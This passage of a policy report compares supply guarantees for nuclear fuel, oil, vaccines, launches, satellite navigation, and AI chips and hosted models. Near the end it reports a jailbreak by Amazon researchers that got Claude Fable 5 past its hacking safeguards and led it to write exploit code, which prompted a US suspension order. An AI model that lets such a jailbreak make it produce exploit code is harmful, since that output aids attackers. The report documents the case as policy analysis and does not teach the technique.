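Ukraine's experience is good evidence for having a second supplier, because its reactors kept running after its original supplier's government invaded. But Ukraine had been preparing since the mid-2000s by modernising its nuclear plants with Westinghouse and European partners, and Westinghouse has almost 30 years' experience with VVER fuel. A country that began looking for a second supplier only when the war started would have had to rely on its fuel stocks.

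Many European operators stockpiled Russian fuel as they prepared to stop buying from Russia, which increased Russian sales in the short run. EU imports of Russian nuclear fuel rose from 314 tonnes to 573 tonnes in 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *Does record-breaking uranium imports from Russia reveal Europe's continued energy vulnerability?*. Nikitin and Gorchakov calculate that EU countries paid Rosatom 70% more for fuel in 2022–25 than in the previous four years.

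Framatome offers a second, less independent alternative. Its production at Lingen will rely on Russian technical support as well as the Russian licence, through a joint venture described in RUSI's *Rosatom is a Military Supplier*. In July 2026, German authorities approved the plant's expansion. Lower Saxony's environment minister, Christian Meyer, said they had no legal grounds to refuse because the EU had not sanctioned Rosatom. A buyer of this fuel would contract with a French company but still be exposed if Russia withdrew its help.

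Framatome is also developing its own design with four European operators and money from Euratom's research programme. This would help most with the smaller VVER-440, which accounts for 15 of the EU's 19 VVERs. In the meantime, Bulgaria has signed a ten-year contract with Westinghouse for one reactor and chosen Framatome for the other, according to Wiener Umweltanwaltschaft's *Update Report Russian Grip on EU Nuclear*.

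Changing the fabricator does not necessarily change the source of the uranium. In 2025 the American operations of Framatome, Global Nuclear Fuel and Westinghouse received about 264 tonnes of Russian enriched uranium.

### Where competition stops protecting buyers

American operators may face a shortage when the waivers end in 2028. Urenco is adding about 700,000 units of yearly enrichment capacity in New Mexico by 2027, about a fifth of what Russia supplied in 2025. Centrus expects its first large new capacity in 2029, and its American competitor General Matter expects its own by the end of the decade. Orano's $5bn plant in Tennessee is expected in 2031. Until this later capacity is available, operators would have to find some 2.6 million units a year in Europe or use their stocks, while European operators also try to replace Russian supply. Bellona expects Western companies to have enough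 capacity in the coming years, but Bloomberg doubts that the United States can meet the 2028 deadline.

Some advanced reactors need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5% and 20% uranium-235 and has hardly any market yet. In March 2025, Price and Ahn wrote that only Russia had commercial capacity to produce it. The American developer TerraPower was considering a supplier with operations in South Africa. In November 2026, Centrus Energy announced that it was making HALEU for commercial customers, but with only 16 centrifuges, and that it had just shipped the first new centrifuge for a larger plant (*Centrus Reports Third Quarter 2026 Results*, 2026). Enrichers want long-term orders before they invest, but a reactor developer without fuel may struggle to attract the customers who would place those orders.

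Competition also protects a buyer less when the sellers it is willing to use have the same political allies. Russia has about 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, Urenco 33%, China's CNNC 15% and Orano 12%. A buyer that rules out Russia and China is left with Urenco and Orano, and Urenco has nearly three quarters of their combined capacity. The governments behind both companies are all close allies of the United States. If they joined an American cut-off, the buyer could turn only to Russia and China.

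## How guarantees for oil, vaccines, rocket launches and satellite navigation performed

No buyer is known to have drawn on a nuclear fuel reserve, so these reserves provide little evidence of how a guarantee works in an emergency. Guarantees for other goods have been tested harder. Oil importers have released emergency stocks together six times, and a vaccine-buying scheme lost its main supplier during a pandemic. European governments twice decided that American promises about space services were not good enough and paid for their own services.

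### Oil

In October 1973 Arab producers cut their oil output and embargoed the United States and the Netherlands for supporting Israel. Oil companies redirected tankers and spread the shortage fairly evenly, but the Netherlands' European partners had been reluctant to promise it any oil. In November 1974, sixteen importing countries agreed to help one another in a future shortage. Their treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program, is the basis of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which is unrelated to the IAEA.

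Each member had to hold emergency stocks equal to 60 days of net imports. Members later raised this to 90 days. If the group lost 7% or more of its oil supplies, every member would cut consumption by 7% and share the remaining oil. If the group lost 12% or more, each would cut consumption by 10%. Another trigger applied when a single member lost more than 7% of its own supplies, in case producers embargoed one country again.

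Suppose two members each use 100 barrels a day. One produces 60 and imports 40, and the other imports all 100. An embargo cuts the second country's imports to 80, so the pair loses 10% of its supply. Each country must cut its consumption to 93 barrels, so together they need 186 and have 180. They take the missing six from their stocks in proportion to their required reserves, which depend on imports, so the first country draws 1.7 and the second 4.3. The first country may then keep 91.3 barrels of its daily supply of 100 and passes the other 8.7 to its partner. The embargoed country's consumption falls by 7% instead of 20%.

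The IEA's staff only had to measure the shortage, whereas the head of the IAEA must establish the cause of a shortage before releasing nuclear fuel. Once the staff reported that oil supplies had fallen far enough, sharing would begin unless a large majority of members voted to stop it, so a few reluctant governments could not block it.

#### Why members did not share oil in 1979

Iran exported about five million barrels a day before its revolution, and those exports stopped at the end of 1978. Saudi Arabia and other producers made up part of the loss. The IEA countries were short by roughly 5%, which was below the trigger. In March 1979 their governments agreed to reduce demand by about two million barrels a day but did little to enforce the agreement. Companies and consumers filled their tanks because they feared a worse shortage, and the extra buying helped more than double the price.

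Sweden asked for help under the single-country trigger. The agency dealt with the request informally and did not start sharing oil. Sweden's own price controls had probably made its shortage worse, because oil companies could earn more by selling elsewhere.

The treaty's drafters had expected importers to run short of oil, but in 1979 the damage came mainly through the price. In 1984, members therefore adopted a more flexible procedure that lets them release stocks together before a shortage reaches 7%. Governments sell the oil on the market to the highest bidder, so officials do not have to direct tankers. A member gets less from this than the treaty promised, because nobody guarantees it any particular barrels. A lower price also benefits everyone, which gives each government some reason to leave the selling to others. To counter this, members agree on a joint volume.

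#### The release of 2026

The IEA coordinated releases of oil stocks in 1991, 2005, 2011 and twice in 2022. The two in 2022 followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and totalled 182.7 million barrels, according to The Business Times' *IEA announces record release of strategic stocks*.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The war blocked most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day. On 11 March all 32 IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels. Enerdata lists 172 million from the United States, 80 million from Japan, 22.5 million from South Korea, 19.5 million from Germany and 13.5 million from Britain.

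The largest contributor had therefore helped to start the war that caused the shortage. This kind of conflict of interest is a serious weakness in the nuclear schemes, but it did not stop the oil release, because the United States also wanted lower prices. An EU diplomat quoted by The Business Times said the pressure for a release had come mainly from the US government.

The promised oil equalled 20 days of the strait's normal traffic, but members could not pump and ship it nearly that fast. Members in Asia and Oceania started releasing oil at once and the others at the end of March, according to the IEA (2026). Fuel Oil News' *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026) reports that the United States expected to take about 120 days to deliver its share, which works out to 1.4 million barrels a day. Oil prices rose again on the day of the announcement because traders doubted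 that the plan could make up for the blocked supply.

Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reports that members had released about 330 million barrels by mid-October. That is an average of 1.5 million barrels a day since the decision, or about a thirteenth of the strait's earlier traffic. Members planned to release roughly another 100 million, which would take the total above the original pledge. Governments still held about 1.1 billion barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026). That was enough for two more years at the average rate, so the volume in storage was not the main constraint.

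The kind of oil also mattered. According to the IEA, most of the release was crude, although European members mainly contributed refined products. By October diesel was scarce. On 2 October the G7, a group of large rich economies, called for the immediate release of 100 million barrels of diesel and crude, but did not specify whether this included what members still owed from March (Hürriyet Daily News, *IEA*). The IEA's members then agreed to prioritise diesel. A country with plenty of crude but too few refineries has much the same problem as a reactor operator that has enriched uranium but nobody to make it into fuel assemblies.

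Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced that the country would start releasing oil as early as 16 March, without waiting for formal approval from the IEA. Japan could do this because the oil was already in the country and under its control. A country that relied on a stock held abroad would have needed someone else's consent and might have had to ship the oil home.

### Vaccines

In 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX, which promised countries a share of future COVID-19 vaccines. It would order from several manufacturers before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Richer countries could pay to take part, and donors would pay for 92 poorer economies. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and to supply countries in proportion to population until each could vaccinate 20% of its people.

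Most rich countries did not depend on COVAX, because they had also signed their own contracts with manufacturers, usually earlier than COVAX and with more money. This put COVAX further back in the queue. In its first months, COVAX relied heavily on one producer, the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence.

Ghana received the first COVAX shipment on 24 February 2021. A month later, as infections in India rose steeply, the Indian government began to hold back vaccine exports. By then, COVAX had received 28 million doses from the Serum Institute. It had expected another 40 million in March and up to 50 million in April. The institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until late November.

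| Date | Doses COVAX had planned to deliver | Doses delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2021 | 170 million | 65 million |
| End of 2021 | 2 billion | More than 900 million |
| End of 2023, when COVAX closed | | Nearly 2 billion |

COVAX delivered almost as many doses as it had promised for 2021, but two years late. By then many people had caught the virus and demand had collapsed.

India halted vaccine exports because it needed the doses for its own population, and a government in that position has far more to gain from keeping them than it could lose in future vaccine sales. India had no quarrel with Ghana or any other recipient, so this was not the kind of political interruption that nuclear planners had in mind. Other producers behaved similarly. The United States gave its own orders priority under a wartime production law, and the European Union required export permits from January 2021.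 Italy used this rule in March to stop 250,000 doses from going to Australia.

COVAX's contracts, like those for nuclear fuel, bound companies, not their governments. In April 2021 the Serum Institute's chief executive said AstraZeneca had sent him a legal notice over late deliveries. COVAX had ordered several other vaccines as insurance. The Serum Institute was also due to supply most of one of these, the Novavax vaccine, which the WHO did not authorise until December 2021.

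Buyers looked for other sources. The African Union arranged its own purchase of 220 million doses from Johnson & Johnson in March 2021 and set a target of making 60% of Africa's vaccines on the continent by 2040. COVAX turned to donations from countries with surplus doses. Many of these doses arrived too close to their expiry date, and poorer countries turned down more than 100 million in December 2021 alone.

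#### Reserving a share before the pandemic

The WHO already had a different kind of guarantee for influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus because foreign companies used such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The samples gave Indonesia some bargaining power, since manufacturers need current strains to make an effective vaccine.

Governments were still negotiating when the H1N1 influenza pandemic began in 2009. The United States had promised to donate a tenth of its vaccine, but postponed the donation until it had enough for Americans at high risk. The WHO eventually sent 78 million donated doses to 77 countries. The first arrived in January 2010, after the main wave had passed in much of the world.

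The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. A vaccine manufacturer that wants virus samples from the WHO's laboratory network must sign a contract and choose at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO or reserve at least 10% for the WHO to buy at affordable prices. It must supply this share in "real time", as doses leave the factory, and may not serve its other customers first. In return for sharing samples, countries without vaccine plants get a claim on output that they did not have in 2009.

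These contracts address COVAX's main weakness, which was timing, and spread the duty to supply over many manufacturers. But like COVAX, they leave governments free to stop exports, as India did. The framework is untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011.

#### The unfinished annex

Governments tried to extend this exchange to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their real-time output of vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as a donation. An annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) is to set out the terms, and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement without it.

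Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and continued talks (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). After another round in November, governments reaffirmed that they wanted a text ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

One dispute is over who must sign a contract. Developed countries want researchers and companies to be able to download genetic sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anyone who did so might design a vaccine without owing the WHO any doses. The influenza framework predates this problem and deals mainly with physical samples. Developers can now often start from a sequence alone, so a country that publishes the sequence has little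 to bargain with, even if it withholds the samples.

Negotiators also disagreed in September over which pathogens to include, and whether to leave out influenza, which has its own framework. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that the meeting was calm and some positions were converging, but that negotiators did not reach a consensus. Even a complete annex would leave the export problem largely unsolved, because the agreement only calls for emergency trade restrictions to be targeted, proportionate and temporary.

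### Rocket launches

In June 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build two communications satellites, called Symphonie, to avoid depending on Intelsat, the international organisation for commercial satellite communications. An American company, Comsat, managed Intelsat and at first held 61% of it. The two countries planned to launch Symphonie on Europa, a rocket that several European countries were developing together, but Europa kept failing, so they also asked the American space agency, NASA, to launch the satellites.

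In October 1968 NASA offered to launch the satellites for a fee, provided that they were experimental. The Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a White House memorandum written a few days later, explains the reasoning. No country could set up a regional system without a launch, which gave the United States a way to protect Intelsat. The memorandum recommended refusing to launch any communications satellite whose use conflicted with Intelsat's objectives. Even Canada should get no exception, because France would immediately ask for the same treatment.

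The condition gave the United States a say in how the satellites were used, much like a prior consent right over nuclear fuel. French officials reacted mildly at first. According to a telegram attached to the memorandum, the head of the French space agency personally thought NASA's answer was good. A foreign ministry official also approved but regretted that it seemed to exclude regular government traffic.

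American terms for other European satellites became harder to rely on. In October 1970 the US government offered to launch a regional satellite unless Intelsat's members found against it. The Europeans understood that opponents would need a two-thirds majority to block a launch, so 26 supporters among the 77 members would be enough to secure one. Four months later the US government said that two thirds would have to vote in favour, which raised the number of supporters needed to 52. An American official described the earlier discussion of such cases as "entirely hypothetical" in a letter that the U.S. State Department has published.

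After Europe cancelled its Europa II rocket in April 1973, the Symphonie satellites had no European launcher, and the Soviet Union could not launch them before 1976. NASA sent a contract in June. The French space agency's history, *Le programme Symphonie* (CNES, 2014), reports that one article required France to promise that the satellites were experimental and would not provide certain services, notably commercial ones. France refused, but West Germany was willing to sign and renegotiate later.

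The governments settled the matter a year later in an exchange of notes, *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites* (1974). France and West Germany confirmed that the satellites were experimental and agreed to respect Intelsat's decisions if that changed. Although the United States had restricted the service, NASA launched the first satellite in December 1974 and the second in August 1975. Thirty-four countries had used the satellites by the time the programme ended in 1984.

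#### Did the American condition produce Ariane?

By the time of that settlement, ten European countries had approved their own rocket, Ariane. *The genesis of Ariane 1*, a history by the manufacturer ArianeGroup, attributes the rocket to the American refusal to launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause". The order of events only partly supports this explanation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
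| October 1968 | NASA offers to launch Symphonie if it is experimental |
| November 1971 | Europa II fails on its first flight |
| January 1972 | President Nixon announces the Space Shuttle, with a promise of frequent, cheap flights |
| March 1972 | The French space agency starts to design a substitute rocket |
| December 1972 | European ministers agree in principle to build it |
| June 1973 | NASA sends the contract with the restrictive article |
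| 31 July 1973 | Ministers meet to approve Ariane, and vote at dawn the next day |
| June 1974 | The governments settle the Symphonie dispute |

The dates come mainly from CNES's history and ESA's *Thirty-five years of Ariane*. The June 1973 contract came too late to explain why France designed Ariane or why ministers supported it in principle. The 1968 offer and the shifting terms of 1970–71 could have influenced both. But European governments had been working on the Europa rocket since the early 1960s, so they wanted their own rocket before the dispute began.

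West Germany owned half of the Symphonie satellites and faced the same clause as France, but it was less keen on Ariane, which suggests that Symphonie was not the main reason for the rocket. West Germany had lost enthusiasm for a European rocket after Europa II failed, and it supported Ariane as part of a bargain that also included Spacelab, a German-led laboratory for the American Shuttle. In the same bargain, Britain got a maritime communications satellite. France offered to pay most of the cost of Ariane and bear the risk of overruns, and asked its partners to pay 40%. *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program*, by the CIA, described a combination of technological, economic, political and prestige motives for Symphonie itself.

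The best evidence for the causal claim comes from André Lebeau, a French space official who later headed CNES. He thought Ariane's supporters would never have obtained a decision if the United States had sold the two launches without special conditions. Lebeau knew the politics well, and the ministers only just reached agreement, so a small change might have altered the outcome. But a French advocate of the rocket would be likely to remember the American condition as decisive whether or not it was. The condition probably helped France win over hesitant partners, but it does not explain why France wanted the rocket.

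Ariane, which first flew in December 1979, also gave satellite owners outside Europe another supplier. Marsh's *ESA Nations Ask What Comes After Ariane* reported that, after the 1986 Challenger accident grounded the Shuttle, Ariane was expected to carry most Western satellites for the next two years.

Europe later lost this independence for a while because its own supplier could not launch large satellites. Russia withdrew its Soyuz rockets in 2022 after invading Ukraine, and Ariane 6, due in 2020, did not fly until July 2024. GPS Daily's *European rocket successfully carries out first commercial mission* describes Ariane 6's first commercial flight as ending the gap. In the meantime the European Commission agreed to pay the American company SpaceX €180m to launch navigation satellites, as The Parliament Magazine's *The EU's space ambition has a rocket problem* reports. In 2025 American companies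 and agencies made 193 launches and European firms made seven.

### Satellite navigation

The satellites that SpaceX launched belong to Galileo, which Europe built to avoid depending on the American Global Positioning System (GPS). The United States designed GPS for its armed forces. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised to let civilians use the system for free.

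His promise did not cover accuracy. From 1990 the US Department of Defense deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, a practice it called "selective availability". Civilian receivers could be wrong by up to 100 metres, while military ones could remove the errors. The department could change the errors from the ground at any time, without modifying receivers. Users also had no buffer, because they could not stockpile positioning data for future use.

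During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the department turned the errors off because American forces did not have enough military receivers and were using civilian ones. All other GPS users got a better signal as well. By the late 1990s the policy was hard to defend, because the US Coast Guard was broadcasting corrections that removed most of the error near American coasts. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold.

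The United States could still have reintroduced the errors, but in 2007 it decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to do so. This decision was more convincing than another statement of intent because a later president could not easily reverse it. The United States gave up only the ability to introduce errors worldwide, and it can still jam GPS over a particular area.

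#### Europe's case for Galileo

The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999. It argued that Europe's transport and communications should not depend on GPS, because the US military controlled the system and the US government gave no legal guarantee of service and accepted no liability for failures. The Commission also wanted European companies to have a larger share of a growing market. The US government lobbied against the plan, partly because it feared that an enemy could use Galileo's signals while American forces were jamming GPS. European ministers approved the project in March 2002.

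By then the errors had been gone for nearly two years. The better service did not change Europe's mind, because Europe still had a commercial motive, and a future president could still degrade or deny the signal.

In 2004 the United States and Europe agreed that GPS and Galileo would use signals that work together and that each side can jam locally without disrupting the other's military service. Galileo therefore protects Europe if the United States switches off or degrades GPS, but it was not meant to keep civilian receivers working in a war zone where American forces want to jam them.

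Galileo began its first services in December 2016. The two systems cost roughly as follows.

| | GPS | Galileo |
|---|---|---|
| Building the system | About $12bn by the mid-1990s | About €10bn by 2016, against an early estimate of some €3bn |
| Keeping it running | More than $1bn a year in recent budgets | About €9bn for 2021–27, including a related European system |
| Price of the basic signal | Free | Free |

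Private investors were supposed to pay for much of Galileo, but that plan collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers took over. The project cost €10bn from 1999 to 2016, three times what its promoters had estimated. That was still cheap insurance, at a little over €1 a year for each person in the EU.

Many users now benefit from both GPS and Galileo. When Galileo stopped working for nearly a week in July 2019, few people noticed, because their phones used GPS instead. Russia and China also run worldwide systems, and ordinary receivers can combine all four. A government that degraded its own civilian signal would therefore gain little and would mainly drive users to the other systems.

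Europe in turn restricted access to its own system, Galileo. Britain had helped to pay for it, but after Britain voted to leave the EU, the other members would not give it full access to the encrypted service for governments and armed forces. Britain announced in 2018 that it would look into building its own system, which it expected to cost £3–5bn, but dropped the plan two years later. Like Iran with Eurodif, Britain had paid for part of a system, but this did not secure its use after relations changed.

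### Why the results differed

| | Stockpile | Reciprocity among members | Number of suppliers | Did the supplier need the good itself in the crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | More than 1.8 billion barrels before the 2026 release, under members' own control | Strong: every net importer must hold stocks | Many, but some share a shipping route | Partly; importers released oil that they also used |
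| COVAX | None at first | Weak: the richest members had other contracts | Few, with one dominant early on | Yes |
| Influenza framework | None; a reserved share of future output | Virus samples in exchange for vaccine | More than a dozen manufacturers under contract | Untested, but it would |
| Symphonie launches | None | None | Two in practice, the United States and the Soviet Union | No |
| Satellite navigation | Impossible | None at first; later each system backed up the others | One dominant at first, now four | Yes, but sharing took nothing away |

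The last column needs careful reading because a supplier's own need for a good can hurt or help buyers. India and the United States both needed what they supplied, yet this hurt vaccine buyers and helped GPS users. Each dose exported to Ghana left one fewer for people in India, whereas an extra GPS receiver does not weaken anyone else's signal. A supplier's own need threatens buyers only if the good is scarce. Oil falls between the two. Each barrel can be burned only once, but if a government sells part of its stock and the price falls, every importer gains, including the government's own country.

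Reciprocity also depends on whether the countries that need help have something to offer in return. IEA members could all expect to be short of oil at some point, and each had stocks to contribute. Ghana had no vaccine to offer India, and rich countries could leave COVAX short without endangering their own supply. Indonesia was an exception because it had virus samples that other countries needed, and the current argument over genetic sequences is largely about whether poorer countries can keep that advantage.

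There are few cases, and any two differ in several ways, so it is hard to isolate one cause. COVAX might have failed even with a second large producer, because most vaccine-making countries were keeping doses at home in early 2021. A stockpile would not have helped, since nobody can store a vaccine against a virus that has not yet appeared. The space cases did not involve a real emergency. Europe built its alternatives in peacetime, relying on American launches and signals throughout. It still needed more than six years from the vote on Ariane to the first flight, and almost 18 from the proposal for Galileo to the first service.

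## How access to AI chips and models can be cut off, and when it has been

How soon a cut-off hurts a buyer of AI depends mostly on which part of the supply chain the buyer relies on. A customer of a hosted model can lose service immediately, as a GPS user can, while the owner of a data centre may have years to adjust.

| What the buyer relies on | Who can stop it | US legal basis | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
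| New chips | The US Commerce Department, by refusing an export licence | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Several years for chips already installed, none for planned expansion |
| Software support for the chips | The chipmaker or the department | The same act, because chip controls also cover related software | Probably months to years |
| Rented computing capacity | The data-centre operator or, for some customers, the department | A rule of November 2026, on disputed authority | The notice period in the contract, or 90 days for existing customers under the new rule |
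| Hosted models | The developer or the department | A letter of June 2026, on disputed authority | Hours |

The buffers for chips and software are rough estimates. An operator that loses software support can keep using the versions it has, but it stops getting security fixes and may struggle to run newer models efficiently. The table leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they have been downloaded.

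The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. Its rules also cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so they can apply to a chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Japan. BIS can also send a company a private "is informed" letter saying it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

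### Chip exports from 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. It would have let eighteen close allies import advanced chips almost freely, and countries such as China and Russia import almost none. Most others, including Poland, Switzerland and India, would each have been capped at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips up to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre companies. A government could have doubled its cap by aligning its technology controls with American ones.

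Countries in the middle tier resented the caps, but the caps also gave them something like a promise of supply, because BIS would normally have approved licences until a country reached its limit. That promise ended after four months, in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and US allies had both protested against the rule. The administration promised a replacement but did not settle what it would contain.

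For the next 18 months, exporters needed licences to sell to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere in the world whose parent company was from China or certain other countries. Most other buyers needed none. Some members of Congress worried more about shortages at home. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of its defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern, but Congress dropped it from the final bill that December. BIS adopted a similar idea in January 2026, when it agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not cause shortages for American customers, and could ship China no more than half the volume they sold at home.

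Both measures were based on the principle that domestic customers come first when a good is scarce, which India applied to vaccines in 2021. Neither gave American buyers priority over allies, but a later Congress could extend the principle to all foreign buyers, including them.

#### The rule of November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally abolished the tiers and caps. BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which advanced chips can now be sent only with a licence, whoever the buyer is. The five new countries are Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which in BIS's view carry "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to places such as China. BIS can add more countries.

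Buyers in those five countries do not need a licence if they have an American headquarters or parent. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that these buyers must report monthly. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. If local firms respond by renting from the American company instead of owning chips, they will lose the buffer of years that ownership provides and depend on a contract that somebody else can end.

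A buyer in France or Japan can still import chips without a licence, but a supplier now needs one if it knows that a data centre, wherever it is, will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit equals the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch figures in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between them. A supplier that cannot find out who the customers are must assume that it needs a licence.

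The rule also applies after the sale. Chips already running abroad can need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to restricted customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This resembles the prior consent rights that suppliers attached to nuclear fuel.

BIS also reinterpreted an older rule at the same time. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that, according to BIS, existing controls had always covered data centres that mainly served Chinese companies remotely. BIS advised companies that had read the controls more narrowly to report their own violations. Nuclear customers complained in the 1970s when suppliers applied new conditions to old contracts, whereas BIS is telling data-centre operators that this condition always applied.

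### Cutting off rented computing power

BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service and fell outside its rules, because the customer received no chips, software or technology. It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over remote access. BIS issued a rule restricting remote access although Congress had not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority and as evidence that the administration was divided over issuing it. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

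Data centres that were already serving restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, which BIS will decide on case by case. Without one, they risk "future export restrictions", which presumably means losing access to new chips. That risk could lead an operator to drop a Chinese customer even if a court might eventually have sided with it.

Early reports suggest that the restrictions could delay the customers' new models. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a source who thought the restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese developer, said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas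 computing power. Analysts told Lin that Chinese-made Huawei chips might replace some of the lost computing power by 2027. The companies can keep offering their existing models in the meantime, so a developer that loses rented capacity falls behind gradually, whereas a customer that loses a hosted model has to stop using it at once.

### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems.

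At 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, republished by News Times (2026).

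Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported this at 12:25am, so the cut-off came at most seven hours after the letter, which customers did not know about. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. But *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) warned that companies might not know which of their tools relied on Fable, because some software switches to the newest model automatically.

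#### The stated grounds

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Officials gave Anthropic a more specific reason orally. Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

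Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as narrow and argued that the same standard would stop almost every new model from every company. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all eight other models the company tested could write the same exploit code, including Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, a hostile intelligence service could still get elsewhere most of what the directive kept from it.

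Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. But it said the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had also examined the safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it followed a clear legal process based on technical facts.

Some observers suspected another motive for the June order. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by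 advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

This case would be awkward for the arbiter of a guarantee. Yudin's categories of interruption assume that a government acts because of something about the buyer. A Canadian bank could have lost Fable because of a quarrel between the American government and an American company, or because of a real security problem, without having done anything wrong. The arbiter would also have had to decide without the letter until Bloomberg published it four days later.

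#### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. His letter did not mention Fable. On 30 June he lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

Fable was slightly less useful when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of attempts but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised American agencies earlier access to future models that matter for national security, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for their tests.

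Lutnick reserved the department's right to require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments, according to Reuters reporting in LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026). "Circumstances" could mean almost anything, so customers cannot predict when the condition will apply. They also have little influence over whether Anthropic meets its commitments. A customer in an allied country could lose the model because the company had failed to report a jailbreak to Washington.

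#### What allied users lost

The directive did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the sudden withdrawal had weakened allies' cyber defences. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) found European officials frustrated that they now depended on decisions made in Washington. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that the administration had decided against an exception even for the G7 countries. That account is second-hand, but no ally is known to have received an exemption before the end of June.

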